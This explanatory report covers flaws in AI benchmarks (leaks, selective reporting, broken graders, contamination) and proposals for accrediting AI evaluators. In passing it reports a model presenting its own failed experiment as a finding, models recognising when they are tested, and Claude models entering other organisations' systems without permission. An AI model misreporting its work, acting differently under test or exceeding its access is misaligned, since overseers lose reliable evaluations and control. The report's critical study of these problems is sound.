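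**Privileged access to a test.** In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recalls that Elliot Glazer, the mathematician who led FrontierMath's development, was shocked and expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Outsiders then learned more about OpenAI's funding of the test. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the questions, and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. When Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%.

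That gap does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. The released model differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, Epoch used a newer version of the question set, and OpenAI may have allowed more computing time or better tools. Such extras can raise scores a lot. The smaller o3-mini, for example, reached 20% with eight tries at each problem, and 32% when it could use the programming language Python.

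The 50 questions that OpenAI couldn't see offered a direct but weak check for a leak. If a model scores 25% on 50 questions, the standard error is about 6 points, so the 95% range extends about 12 points either way. The check could easily have missed any gain of a few points from OpenAI's access to the other questions.

**Selective reporting.** Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the Arena had let a few companies enter many private variants of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4.

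Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose a company enters ten versions of Model X in 500 contests each, and every version would win 70% of its contests in the long run. Their results will vary by luck, and the best of the ten will on average win about 73%. Real variants also differ in quality, or in how well they suit the voters. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants and keeping the best added about 100 points to the Arena score. A model with a 100-point Arena lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

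Customers may not even get the selected variant, because the Arena did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one on sale. Some companies also had more opportunity to study the test. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received less than a third. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

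Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the Arena. They disclosed this, and said they became suspicious when one of their models appeared in unusually few contests. Cohere had a motive to find fault, but it was also able to enter private variants itself and see what happened, an option that an outsider with no stake in the rankings might never have learned about.

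### When everyone gets the same wrong number

Reproduction can expose changed settings and missing results, but it is much less useful for detecting a bad grader, because a second laboratory normally uses the same one.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which the Network recommends to evaluators, gives an example from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In some of its airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, so the correct outcome is to leave the booking alone. The grader checked the final state of the booking, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, and would have done so in any laboratory. Zhu and colleagues used such cases to develop the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which helps designers check that only a model with the relevant skill can pass a task and that the grader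 recognises a real success. They estimated that such faults can distort a model's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. The company behind τ-bench has since released a successor, τ²-bench.

**Rejecting correct answers.** SWE-bench Verified had the opposite problem. Each task comes with hidden tests, and a model passes only if its code passes all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In one task, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the instructions didn't give, so a working fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the instructions didn't mention.

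OpenAI audited only the SWE-bench Verified tasks that were giving a model trouble, so it is a misreading to report that "59% of SWE-bench Verified is broken." The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full set. A model could therefore score at most roughly 84% without guessing or remembering details that the instructions left out. The best score was already 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

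The tasks were prone to contamination because they came from public software projects, whose code AI developers commonly use for training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions didn't name, yet the model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material, with up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number.

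OpenAI's examples show that contamination occurred at all three companies, but OpenAI did not publish a rate or a corrected score for each model, so readers can't tell how many points it added. Reproducing the results wouldn't reveal this either, because a model that has memorized an answer can still give it when someone else runs the test.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The next day, a post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from it, analysed with Claude's help. In one task, the original programmers had mistakenly made the command "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later fixed this, but the benchmark had copied their tests from before the fix, so a correct program failed. Many other tests barely checked whether the requested feature worked.

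OpenAI came to a similar conclusion more than four months later. It withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27% of the public set), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34%). By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

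The engineers thought the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was a test so lax that incomplete work could pass. Another 25% or so were broken in other ways, mostly because the tests were too strict or the instructions too vague or misleading. A model that failed all of that second group could score no more than about 75%. The leading model scored higher, so it must have passed some tests that the engineers considered unfair, whether by guessing, by luck or from memory. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro too, though less than in its predecessor.

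The February audit shows what outsiders can do when a benchmark is public. The auditor needed no privileged access and posted the full results for others to check. A commenter who audited the entire set gave a lower estimate, that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. The three audits disagree about the rate, partly because they counted different faults, but none of them justifies treating a lead of a few points on SWE-Bench Pro as meaningful. No single benchmark has clearly replaced SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI wants experienced programmers to write new tasks from scratch, rather than have software collect them from old projects.

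Benchmarks written by experts can still contain many errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted every problem in FrontierMath, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human checks, Epoch released a second version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Scores from before June 2026, including both figures for o3, therefore can't be compared with later ones.

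The corrected test did not stay hard for long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part, which means the model missed about one of the 43 problems. Epoch has since turned to problems that no human has solved, with the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems.

OpenAI and Epoch found these errors with the help of AI models, and OpenAI says such checks were too expensive or impractical at scale until recently. More corrections of this kind are likely. An unaudited benchmark may be no better than one with published faults.

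### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test can have fair tasks, an accurate grader and reproducible scores, and still not measure what people think it does. Bean and colleagues found that many of the 445 benchmarks claimed to measure broad qualities, such as reasoning or safety, without clearly defining them. If a benchmark's designers haven't said what they mean by "reasoning", a reader can't tell whether a high score is evidence of it.

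Epoch AI tested how far benchmark scores carry over to ordinary office work. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied in November 2026. Hong (2026) explains in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave these and four other models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and no model fully met the standard on any task.

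The percentages are the share of items on a grading sheet that a model's work satisfied. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an October report on an earlier round of tests, warns that a task scored at 65% is still a failure, because an employee who handed in such work would have to revise it. In one of its examples, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models. Human evaluators make this elicitation mistake too, and a model could make it on every benchmark it was asked to run.

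The 17-point gap is good evidence that equal index scores don't imply equal usefulness at Epoch, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 would do better work elsewhere. The October round contained only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a model could gain a 17-point lead by scoring 47 points higher on four tasks and the same on the rest. Graders at one organisation also have their own tastes, for instance in what makes a chart too cluttered.

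Another test from the same month put the models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, though the researchers thought it bad at software engineering. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, chose fields in which it expects the most advanced models to be most valuable, and left out others such as government and real estate. If the tasks are spread evenly, each field has about 19. On 19 pass-or-fail tasks, a model that scores 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so a ranking within any one field could easily change with a different set of tasks.

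Neither result refutes the other, because an average depends on what goes into it. The same is true of Epoch's index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A company that chose a programming assistant by the overall ranking would choose wrongly. Index scores also change over time, so they are safest to compare when they come from the same date. Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166 in Epoch's October newsletter, probably because Epoch had added results since Lee's calculation.

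### What outsiders are checking now

Much of the newest independent work examines the tests as well as the models. Epoch has begun to publish reviews of other people's benchmarks. Of the eight in the October batch, it rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and found too little information to judge the other four. These reviews may be more useful to a non-specialist than another leaderboard, since it takes a minute to look up whether Epoch has reviewed a benchmark mentioned in a headline. But they cover only a small fraction of the benchmarks in use.

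METR tested publicly available models again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Epoch and Artificial Analysis also re-run well-known benchmarks after models go on sale. But as *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out, people mostly quote the companies' own figures, which come out on launch day, when a model gets the most attention. A journalist who can wait a week or two may be able to compare the company's figure with an independent one.

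### What outsiders cannot re-run

Cost limits how much anyone can check. On FrontierMath, Epoch lets a model use up to a million tokens on each problem, so one pass through the 326 private problems could take 326 million tokens. Tests that people grade by hand also need many hours of skilled work. Evaluators can save money by using fewer tasks or smaller budgets, but this makes the results less accurate. The Network says it is still an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

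When a developer withdraws a model that it never allowed others to download, nobody can reproduce the model's published scores any more. Leaderboards also retire models. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had quietly stopped using 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The Arena calculates each model's score from its wins and losses against other models, so a retired model's score reflects opponents and prompts from an earlier period. The Arena may never have compared it with newer models.

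Keeping a test private protects it from contamination but prevents most people from repeating it. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls organisations that hide some or all of their testing process "private evaluators", and includes Chatbot Arena and Scale AI, the company that made SWE-Bench Pro, among them. With a private test, outsiders depend on its owner to notice and admit mistakes. Epoch did so with FrontierMath, but only after companies and journalists had quoted scores from the faulty version for a year and a half. As a compromise, the owner can let a second organisation run the private questions under a promise of secrecy, which would at least catch errors in how the owner ran them.

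Models that recognise tests present a different problem, because a second laboratory may reproduce the clues that revealed the first test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 transcripts. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Those models are now old, but Apollo's results for GPT-5.5 suggest that the problem persists.

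Whether a model recognises that it is being tested hardly matters when it has solved a hard programming problem. But if five laboratories all find that a model refuses to help with sabotage, and it recognised the test each time, they have learned little about what it would do for a real saboteur. Outsiders can make their tests look more like ordinary use, but to find out whether the model still recognised them, they need its reasoning traces or access to its internal workings. For most leading models, the developer decides who gets either.

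## Relying on accredited evaluators

Outsiders who cannot rerun a test can still ask whether someone competent has checked the people who ran it. Most people already rely on such checks outside AI. Patients rarely ask whether the laboratory that ran their blood test calibrated its equipment, because an official body inspects laboratories and can withdraw its approval from bad ones. Supporters of accreditation want AI evaluation to work the same way. A newcomer would then only need to find out whether an evaluator holds the right accreditation, which is much easier than judging its methods.

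Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* makes this case through interviews with people who sell AI assurance, the independent checking of AI systems. Fathom is a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, would set up accreditation first, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate." Large companies that want an evaluation now tend to call one of a few well-known evaluators. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues that taking payment from customers will always make evaluators look less impartial, so someone above them has to enforce the rules. Both firms could win business from an accreditation scheme, but Brown and Sullivan also admit something sellers don't usually volunteer, that their own industry has no reliable way to prove its quality.

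Fathom's main precedent is financial auditing. Before the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, investors had no standard way to check a company's account of its finances. Today's shared accounting rules and oversight took decades to build, often in response to a scandal. Even then, a license didn't guarantee a reliable audit. Enron and WorldCom had both used Arthur Andersen, a licensed auditor. The two companies' frauds led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to inspect auditors.

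### From a standard to a certificate

People often use "accredited" and "certified" as if they meant the same thing. An accreditation body accredits an evaluator, and the evaluator then tests or certifies something else. For a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water, the chain works like this:

1. Experts agree on a standard for how such laboratories should operate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main ones jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO does not accredit or certify anyone itself.
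2. An accreditation body takes on the job of checking laboratories against the standard. The UK has one national body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and the US has several, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) and A2LA. These bodies have a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 17011, and review one another under international agreements.
3. The accreditation body reads the laboratory's procedures, interviews its staff and watches them work. It may also check how the laboratory does on samples whose lead content is already known. If satisfied, it accredits the laboratory for a list of named activities, called the scope, and comes back regularly to check again.
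4. The laboratory tests the water and issues a report, which can carry the accreditation body's symbol.

UKAS accredits the laboratory but does not test the water itself, so it is the laboratory that vouches for the result. Accreditation covers only specific tests, and a laboratory accredited to test for lead may not be accredited to test for bacteria.

Four ISO standards are likely to come up in claims about AI.

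| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Skilled staff, suitable equipment, valid methods, margins of error, impartiality | Whether the test measures the danger the reader cares about |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, which examine a product or process and often rely on professional judgement | Competence, consistency, impartiality | Whether another good inspector would agree |
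| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that make or use AI | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews | How any particular model behaves |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 | Auditors' knowledge of AI, conduct of the audit, impartiality | How any particular model behaves |

ISO/IEC 17025 is the closest fit for benchmarks and hacking tests. A laboratory that invents its own method has to show that it suits its intended use, and must state in its reports that the results apply only to the items tested. An AI evaluator's results would therefore apply only to one version of Model X, with particular settings and safeguards, just as a water laboratory's results apply only to one sample. The developer might replace that version the following week.

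ISO/IEC 17020 could suit a review of a company's safeguards, where the evaluator has to exercise judgement. Its 2012 edition allows several types of inspection body, including departments that inspect their own parent company's work, so accreditation doesn't guarantee that the evaluator comes from outside the company.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest of the four to misread, because it can be mistaken for a safety rating of a company's models. It covers the company's AI management system, meaning its procedures for setting policy, assigning responsibility and dealing with risk. An auditor can confirm that Model X's developer has a written process for assessing risks, that a named manager runs it and that staff follow it, but the developer could pass on every point and still decide to accept a high risk. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification. By September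 2026 it had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The certification doesn't guarantee that such incidents won't happen, so they don't show that the auditors did a bad job.

Some AI certificates come from outside this chain. The engineers' association IEEE runs the CertifAIEd scheme, which charges new lead assessors $999 a year for a licence and offers a paid listing in a registry of assessed products. A licence from a scheme's owner may be respectable, but it is different from accreditation by an outside body.

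Unlike a toaster's safety mark, even a good certificate for a model would go out of date quickly and might not apply to every use. Fathom points out that a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today, and that one model can be used in a customer-service chatbot, a clinical tool and a loan decision, and fail differently in each. Rumman Chowdhury, who now runs the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence PBC, says that marketing the same product to under-18s instead of adults can change what an evaluator needs to test.

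### Who accredits, who pays and who chooses

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (September 2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, surveys American proposals from legislators, the executive branch and industry. According to its companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), some proposals call for audits of particular uses, such as hiring. Others would license a market of private verifiers, create a single testing body, give a government agency the power to approve models before release, or place outsiders inside the companies.

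In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose the most centralised plan for private auditors, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. AI companies that opted in would pay fees into the system, and the clearinghouse would decide which auditor examined which company. Auditors would then have much less reason to please the companies. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India supports this.

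Garcia and Siegel Singh write that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. That is too strong, since government institutes test some models and Epoch AI runs its own benchmarks. They are right that developers usually choose who does the deeper evaluations. The opt-in fee weakens their plan for a clearinghouse, because developers with more to hide have less reason to join. The clearinghouse is a proposal from a policy organisation, and setting it up would probably take an act of Congress.

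Fathom and others promote schemes in which licensed **independent verification organisations** (IVOs) would compete for customers. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* describes a session for congressional staff in December 2025 that promoted a marketplace connecting assurance providers with developers, businesses that use AI and other customers. In such a market, the customer normally picks and pays the verifier. Supporters expect competition to improve testing methods faster than a government rulebook could, but verifiers could also compete by being lenient. The government would have to notice this and revoke their licences.

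Legislators have taken up these schemes. An early version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft not yet introduced as a bill, which has a section on independent verification. The draft would require developers of large models to use IVOs, according to *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?* (2026), a blog post from Airia, a company that sells AI security software. The VET AI Act, a Senate bill whose text appears on congress.wiki, defines external AI assurance as an "independent and impartial evaluation."

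The UK government decided to develop the AI assurance profession first and perhaps accredit it later. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by DSIT, the science and technology ministry of the time, counted 524 companies in a UK market worth about £1 billion a year. The government promised a consortium to develop the profession, a framework of the skills an assurer needs, and a fund for new assurance methods. According to Bourne and Leader's *Trusted third party AI assurance*, a law firm's summary, it remained open to formal accreditation once the industry had matured.

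The government changed in 2026, and the official website now labels the roadmap as a paper of the Starmer government. No official statement appears to set out which parts the new government has kept, but the main projects are still running. The consortium started work in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for computing, with the technologist Emma McGuigan as chair, Computer Weekly reported. Its tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, the skills framework and a study of what information assurers need from companies, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has opened a Centre for AI Measurement. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) puts the government's investment in the centre at £10.5 million and describes it as a central part of the innovation fund. The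 fund is worth £11 million in all (*UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund*, 2026), so the centre may account for nearly all of it.

On 30 November 2026, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway." TechUK represents technology companies and has an interest in the market growing, but the consortium and the centre both exist. The present government has also promised support for AI verification, which it describes as checking claims about how AI systems were developed and tested. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) left the details for "the coming months." None of these projects yet gives customers a list of accredited evaluators.

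To speed this up, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) suggest in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS "certify" ("accredit" in ISO's vocabulary) the firms that meet them. Buyers would then have a list of approved suppliers, but for now this is only a suggestion.

The EU's scheme has the firmest legal basis of these. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to assess and reduce that risk. It does not explicitly require audits of how they run their evaluations, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) explains. The requirement for outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must bring in qualified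 independent evaluators and give them free access to the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they searched early and found nobody qualified.

The second exception makes the definition of "qualified" important, because a strict one could leave developers with nobody to appoint. In July 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence from the developer's management, money and operations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, describes the scoring system as the Office's current view, which may change. The Act is law and the Code is voluntary, but the scoring system is still a proposal.

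For most high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions on loans, the Act lets the provider carry out the required conformity assessment itself, although Fortune reports that the assessment must be external. A conformity mark on a lending system therefore may not mean that an outside evaluator has assessed it.

| Scheme | Status, December 2026 | Who approves evaluators | Who pays them | Who chooses them | Who is liable for harm |
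|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Idea | A new federal body | AI companies, through opt-in fees | The clearinghouse | Not among its four recommendations |
| IVOs | State bills, federal discussion draft | A state or federal authority | Usually the customer | Usually the customer | Varies; some versions protect certified developers |
| UK roadmap | Government policy without legal force | Nobody yet | The customer | The customer | Not among its three commitments |
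| EU evaluators | Binding Act, voluntary Code, proposed scoring | The AI Office would score them | Normally the developer | The developer | The developer still answers for its duties under the Act |

Changing who pays for an evaluation may achieve little if the same party still chooses the evaluator, since an evaluator that wants repeat business has to please whoever chooses it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a middle course, in which AI companies pay into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would set its own criteria for who counts as an independent assessor.

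### Whether government should do the testing

Some people would rather have civil servants test the most dangerous capabilities than license private firms to do it. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues conclude that public bodies should play a larger role where preventing the harm matters most and everyone else has the wrong incentives. AI companies have an interest in favourable results, and private evaluators may too if the companies are their main customers. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may also require classified information, which private firms can rarely handle at scale. The paper cites a study of nine other industries, in which public bodies were more involved in high-risk audits that used sensitive information.

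They also note that government testing is expensive and does little to help a wider field of evaluators develop, while private firms often adapt faster and attract rarer skills. The secrecy argument is weak for many biology tests, because asking a model to troubleshoot an ordinary laboratory procedure requires no security clearance. They propose dividing the work between government and private evaluators according to each test's risk and the expertise and access it requires. Accreditation is one of the measures they suggest for the private evaluators' share.

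UK AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and UK AISI went without access for 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A government tester without legal powers can therefore lose access because of a decision in another country. Legislation could partly fix this for models sold in Britain, but a private evaluator with a good contract might have had a better chance of keeping its access that month.

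Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the testing under federal oversight because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened American agencies' independence and expertise and exposed them to more partisan influence. But the clearinghouse that accredits and assigns the auditors would also be a federal body, so political appointees who could pressure a government tester could pressure the clearinghouse too.

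Government testing is simplest when the task is narrow and the agency can keep the test data secret. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that NIST began a voluntary programme of this kind in July 2026. Developers submit models and NIST runs them on secret data, which reduces the risk of contamination, the main weakness of public benchmarks. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and have little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

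### What the White House accord promises

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on the most advanced AI models. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an outsider to check it too, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of it.

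The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the third layer as committing each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended." This promise is narrower than it may sound, because an auditor could truthfully report that controls worked as intended even if the company intended very little. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, which doesn't by itself make them public. Trump called the accord morally binding. Mascellino notes that it creates no new legal requirements but leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

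Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was now checking, or agree to a scope that left out the biggest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosed conflicts, stated methods and independent review of the assessors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate."

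Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would benefit if companies had to buy what she recommends. Anyone can check her criticism, though, by reading the third layer, which doesn't define "independent." Her remedy deserves more suspicion than her criticism, because alternatives such as a government tester or a central office that assigns auditors would benefit Schellman less.

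### Whether there is enough to accredit against

An accreditation body can check only what the field knows how to check. Brown calls AI assurance "the Wild West" and says no hard standards define what counts as sufficient testing. Chowdhury says that in every engagement she has to help the client work out what "good" means. Sullivan says the term "AI audit" has so many meanings that people often don't know whether they are discussing a company's procedures or a model's bias. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which doesn't sell assurance, also considers it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers want to measure.

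Suppose, for example, that 60% of AI evaluators are competent. If an accreditation body approves 90% of the competent ones and 30% of the others, about 82% of accredited evaluators will be competent, so accreditation is quite informative for a customer. If the body knows so little that it also approves 80% of the others, the figure falls to 63%. A customer who relies on that accreditation does little better than one who picks an evaluator at random, but probably feels much safer.

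Accreditation could also give a bad test more authority than it deserves. Many tasks in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct programs, and for a long time nobody noticed how many. An accredited laboratory could have run the benchmark with well-trained staff and excellent records and still reported scores that were too low. It might have looked for faults sooner, because accredited laboratories must use valid methods, but only if its assessors knew what to look for.

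Fathom replies that standards can start as a minimum. Chowdhury would specify the goals that every evaluation has to achieve and leave the choice of tests open. Even without a settled science of measuring danger, an accreditation body could already check whether an evaluator defines what it is testing, keeps full logs, reports margins of error and discloses who paid. The EU's proposed scoring similarly rates the evaluator's qualifications and independence. Accreditation bodies are also preparing. IAF, their international forum for certification, has joined an AI quality consortium formed by UKAS and the testing industry's trade body.

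This reply seems right for the basics, but it works less well for dangerous-capability tests. In those tests, it is usually hardest to tell whether the evaluator tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do, and logs and qualifications are only indirect evidence of that.

Others want shorter intervals between checks. Desai describes a new product from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an AI certification company. It combines an ordinary audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. TechUK wants continuous monitoring. Quarterly tests are an improvement on annual ones, though some developers release new models more than once a quarter.

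### Who might benefit from the barrier

Any entry requirement protects established evaluators. The fund that Tech Policy Press describes would expect assessors to have "a demonstrated track record in red-teaming" (attacking systems to find their weaknesses). This is sensible for people who will handle dangerous material, but a new firm might not get the work it needs to build a track record. The people who know enough to write the requirements will often have to meet them too. The Commission chose the organisations for its workshop partly for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models, which made them useful advisers but also likely to score well themselves.

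Desai, whose firm would collect the fees, concedes that assurance could also become too expensive for smaller AI companies. A large developer can spread the cost of an audit over a billion users.

Proponents point out that the present arrangement already favours incumbents. If large companies call the same few evaluators because they have no other sign of quality, accreditation would at least give newcomers something to show them. Garcia and Siegel Singh want part of the industry's money to support new auditing firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that free tools such as Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, lower the cost of starting one. Whether accreditation helps or hinders new firms will depend on details such as the fee and whether applicants can prove their skill in a practical test instead of with past contracts.

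### Whether a certificate becomes a shield

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people." The early version of California's SB 813, for example, would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. If a certified developer's model gave a dangerous answer and someone was hurt, the victim would have had to overcome that protection in court, even if the verifier had never tested for that kind of answer.

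Evaluators may need some protection from liability because, according to Fathom, it is almost entirely unresolved whether the evaluator, the developer or the business using an AI system is liable when the system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. Evaluators may avoid the field if a single mistake could ruin them, and insurers can't easily price the risk without rules on liability. Brown wants insurance designed for AI auditors. Fathom insists that clearer rules should not excuse shoddy work. The US agency NTIA suggested in an earlier policy report that independent evaluation may need liability in some cases, perhaps for auditors, and protection from it in others.

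Protecting an honest evaluator from unlimited legal claims is easier to justify than protecting the developer it certified. If a certificate protects the developer in court, the developer has a strong reason to choose the evaluator that grants certificates most easily, and the public loses the chance to learn about problems through lawsuits. A narrower rule could let a court consider the certificate as evidence that the developer took care, but only for the risks and model version the evaluator examined.

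### New York City's hollow audits

New York City has already tried mandatory audits of AI. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that screens candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and tell candidates about the software.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for employers' audit reports and required notices to candidates, as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices from 13.

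The study doesn't show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only when a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers largely judge that for themselves. An employer that posts nothing may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." It prevents the public from judging either the employers or the law.

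Nearly all the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8, the usual rule-of-thumb threshold below which a ratio raises concern in American employment cases. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish.

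Enforcement did little to help. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Supporters of accreditation can fairly reply that the city never tried it. The rules require an auditor to be impartial and to have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but not to be accredited. The Center for Democracy and Technology blames the law's scope, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Accrediting the auditors might have improved the 18 reports, but it would have done nothing about the 373 employers that published none, because companies could decide whether the law applied to them.

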